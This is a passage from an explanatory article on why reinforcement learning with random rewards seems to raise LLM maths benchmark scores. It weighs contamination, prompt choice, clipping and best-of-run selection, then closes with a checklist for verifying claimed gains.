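A different explanation is that the model had already memorized the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) by showing models only the first part of each problem. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only this opening, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7.

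| Given the first 60% of each problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a MATH-500 problem exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| Gives the right answer on MATH-500 | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Completes a LiveMathBench problem exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gives the right answer on LiveMathBench | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench problems came out after the Qwen2.5 models. The two AIME competitions show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems exactly and none of the 2025 problems. Such differences are hard to explain without contamination, meaning that the older problems, or close copies of them, were in the training data.

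To see whether random rewards help on problems the model can't have memorized, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily, eventually passing the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, performance was unstable and didn't reliably improve, and it collapsed when the rewards favoured wrong answers.

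These problems differ from MATH-500 in more ways than being new. A typical answer is 8586.00036544592, and reaching it depends more on careful arithmetic than on choosing a method. A model that gains on MATH-500 by setting out its reasoning as code might gain nothing on these problems, even if it had memorized no test problems. The correct reward was also more informative than usual, because it gave partial credit for answers close to the right number. The experiment shows that random rewards can't replace correct ones on this task, but it doesn't prove that memory caused the whole gain on MATH-500.

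Some evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was not just recalling memorized answers. Lambert reports that the model stayed accurate when the numbers in common benchmark problems were changed, which would make a memorized answer wrong. He suspects that its training included many versions of the same questions with different numbers, which would teach it a method for a familiar kind of question. *Spurious Rewards* adds that the model's code reasoning was less robust to changes in wording.

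*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorized answers inside the network. By changing the activity of particular layers and neurons, it finds that the middle layers retrieve the answers and later layers adapt to what was retrieved. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes part of the conclusion, since a model could also start getting a question right because it learned the required format.

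A chat template wraps the question in markers for the user's and the model's turns. Wu and colleagues found that using one sharply reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been trained on conversations. Training with random rewards then brought accuracy roughly back to its level without the template.

Changing the prompt can raise a model's score almost as much as training with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt with meaningless filler text, of the kind designers use to fill a page, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Random rewards had raised it by 21.4 points.

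Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported for models before training with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers had reported scores that were too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did with a suitable prompt and settings.

### Stronger models and unused skills

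Contamination in Qwen doesn't seem to fully explain the gains, because Chen and colleagues found that random rewards can also help other models. The Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved with and without clipping, and so did QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, when it trained on AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker but may also be contaminated, didn't achieve similar gains.

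Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain the improvements. The Llama result only weakly supports this, because they also say that both its base model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500. It does show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. The failure of the smaller Qwen model suggests that contamination alone isn't enough.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. Under a perfect grader, the rewards of the correct answers, each minus the group average, add up to $n(G-n)/G$. Random rewards lose part of this total by rewarding wrong answers or failing to reward right ones. The average loss is

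$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

In a group of 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The loss also varies less in the second case, with a standard deviation of 0.66 instead of 1. This fits the smoother accuracy curves that Chen and colleagues saw for stronger models.

The formula doesn't explain why accuracy would rise. The average loss exactly equals the total that a perfect grader would have given, so correct answers get no net advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula also gives a loss of 1.75 when only 2 of 16 answers are correct, so a low loss isn't limited to strong models.

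Mao and colleagues tested whether the answers themselves matter by training two models on the same answers. The models were two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, after training on a more selective mixture that included maths. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to generated arithmetic word problems. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, using the same coin tosses, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

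| Source of the answers | Model in training | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to reachability, the highest average performance that a given model can reach through further training with a given method, information and budget. A model might have most of the skills a task requires but not use them reliably, and even uninformative training might then make it use them more.

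The best scores exaggerate the difference between the checkpoints. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, its best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for almost all of the average gain of 4.5. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. The earlier checkpoint's average without its best run is about 0.2 points, so there is hardly any difference once the best runs are left out. The comparison using the later checkpoint's answers is more convincing. Without the best runs, the average gains there are 11.7 points for the later checkpoint and 2.3 for the earlier one.

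Even that difference may partly reflect the starting scores. The same small change in log-odds moves accuracy almost five times as much when accuracy starts at 13.5% as when it starts at 2.5%.

Picking the best of several runs also reintroduces the answer key, because someone has to score the runs to find the best. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing among eight runs can add at most three bits of information. They warn that this doesn't limit the performance gain, since one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one.

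The average effect wasn't consistent either. In a larger experiment, each of 12 checkpoints from the later stage of training trained on its own answers. The average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three checkpoints. The largest average came from eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. An earlier search over 1,224 runs had helped to choose the training settings. The loss in random-reward runs also included a small term that lowered the probability of every sampled token, so the random rewards weren't the only influence on training.

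Another test replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the prompt contained only random tokens, no evaluation in any of the 32 runs was above 23%, although the weights had changed by a similar amount. The model can't have been recalling answers to the training questions, because the prompts contained no questions. The instruction apparently led it to write something like maths, which training could then strengthen.

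Such a gain could still be shallow. Answers were limited to 96 tokens, so a model that learned to be brief enough to finish would score higher. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may only have learned to produce correct answers more reliably.

### Which explanations can be true together

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the abilities a model already has from what makes it use them. A model may have memorized answers, code-like reasoning, a familiar format or half-learned arithmetic but not show them reliably. Clipping and random drift could make it show them more often. Wu and colleagues combine the two in their explanation. They say that the memorized answers to MATH-500 consist of likely tokens, and that clipping strengthens likely tokens once the model has learned the format. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, typical tokens had a probability of about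 0.5, so clipping kept their probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

Studies disagree about whether these gains depend on clipping. Shao and colleagues found that the average gain disappeared without clipping, while Chen and colleagues found that runs without it often improved, on the same model. Differences in prompts and training data may explain the disagreement, and so may chance, because these runs vary so much. Mao and colleagues recorded no clipping in an early set of 55 runs, some of which used random rewards, and report that gains still occurred. Clipping therefore isn't necessary for every gain, though it may make gains more likely on some models.

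The gains can't always require contamination, because OLMo-2 improved on newly generated problems, though its later training data included many problems of the same type. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, the evidence for contamination and a poor starting prompt is much more direct than the evidence for hidden reasoning ability. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) still call the cause of the gains an open question and note that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

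### How to check a claimed gain

The following checks don't require knowing which explanation is right. The cheapest comes first.

1. **Score the untrained model properly.** Try several prompts, with and without the chat template, and allow enough tokens for a full answer. Choose the prompt on separate problems, then use the same answer checker before and after training. Gupta and Joshi report that the way software extracts the answer can change MATH scores by up to 10 points.

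2. **Repeat the training with random rewards.** The best version shuffles the real rewards among the answers in each group. This keeps the number of zero-variance groups the same. If half of the groups normally have equal rewards, a fair coin would produce about twice as many updates as the real grader, which is not a fair comparison. For training on votes or confidence, shuffle those scores instead. A separate run that rewards only the answer format can show how much of the remaining gain comes from formatting.

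3. **Use several seeds and compare averages.** Suppose training has no average effect, but final scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 16 runs will still show a gain of about 18 points on average. With the same variation, it would take about 14 runs of each kind for a difference of 7.7 points, the gap between correct and random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, to reach twice its standard error.

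4. **Test on clean problems.** These should be newer than the model or freshly generated, but similar in kind to the original test. The counting problem could ask for multiples of 4 or 7 up to 1,400, where the answer is 350 + 200 − 50 = 500. Changing the numbers only rules out a stored answer, so some problems should also need a different method. Showing the model the first 60% of each original problem is a quick way to look for contamination.

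5. **Repeat the experiment on a second model family.** Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. A second size of Qwen isn't enough, because the two models may share training data.

6. **Use an unbiased update rule.** One option is RLOO with a single update per batch, no clipping, no division by answer length, and samples from the model's own unmodified probabilities. Random rewards should then give a roughly flat average, while a real signal should still help. The learning rate may need to be lower, since removing clipping can make training unstable.

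Suppose a model scores 50% with its default prompt and averages 76% after training, for a claimed gain of 26 points. A better prompt raises the untrained model's score to 65%, and training with shuffled rewards produces an average of 70%. Only the 6-point difference between shuffled and real rewards then depends on which answers earned the rewards. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, this difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points with five runs of each kind. That is reasonable evidence of a small gain, if the gain also appears on clean problems.
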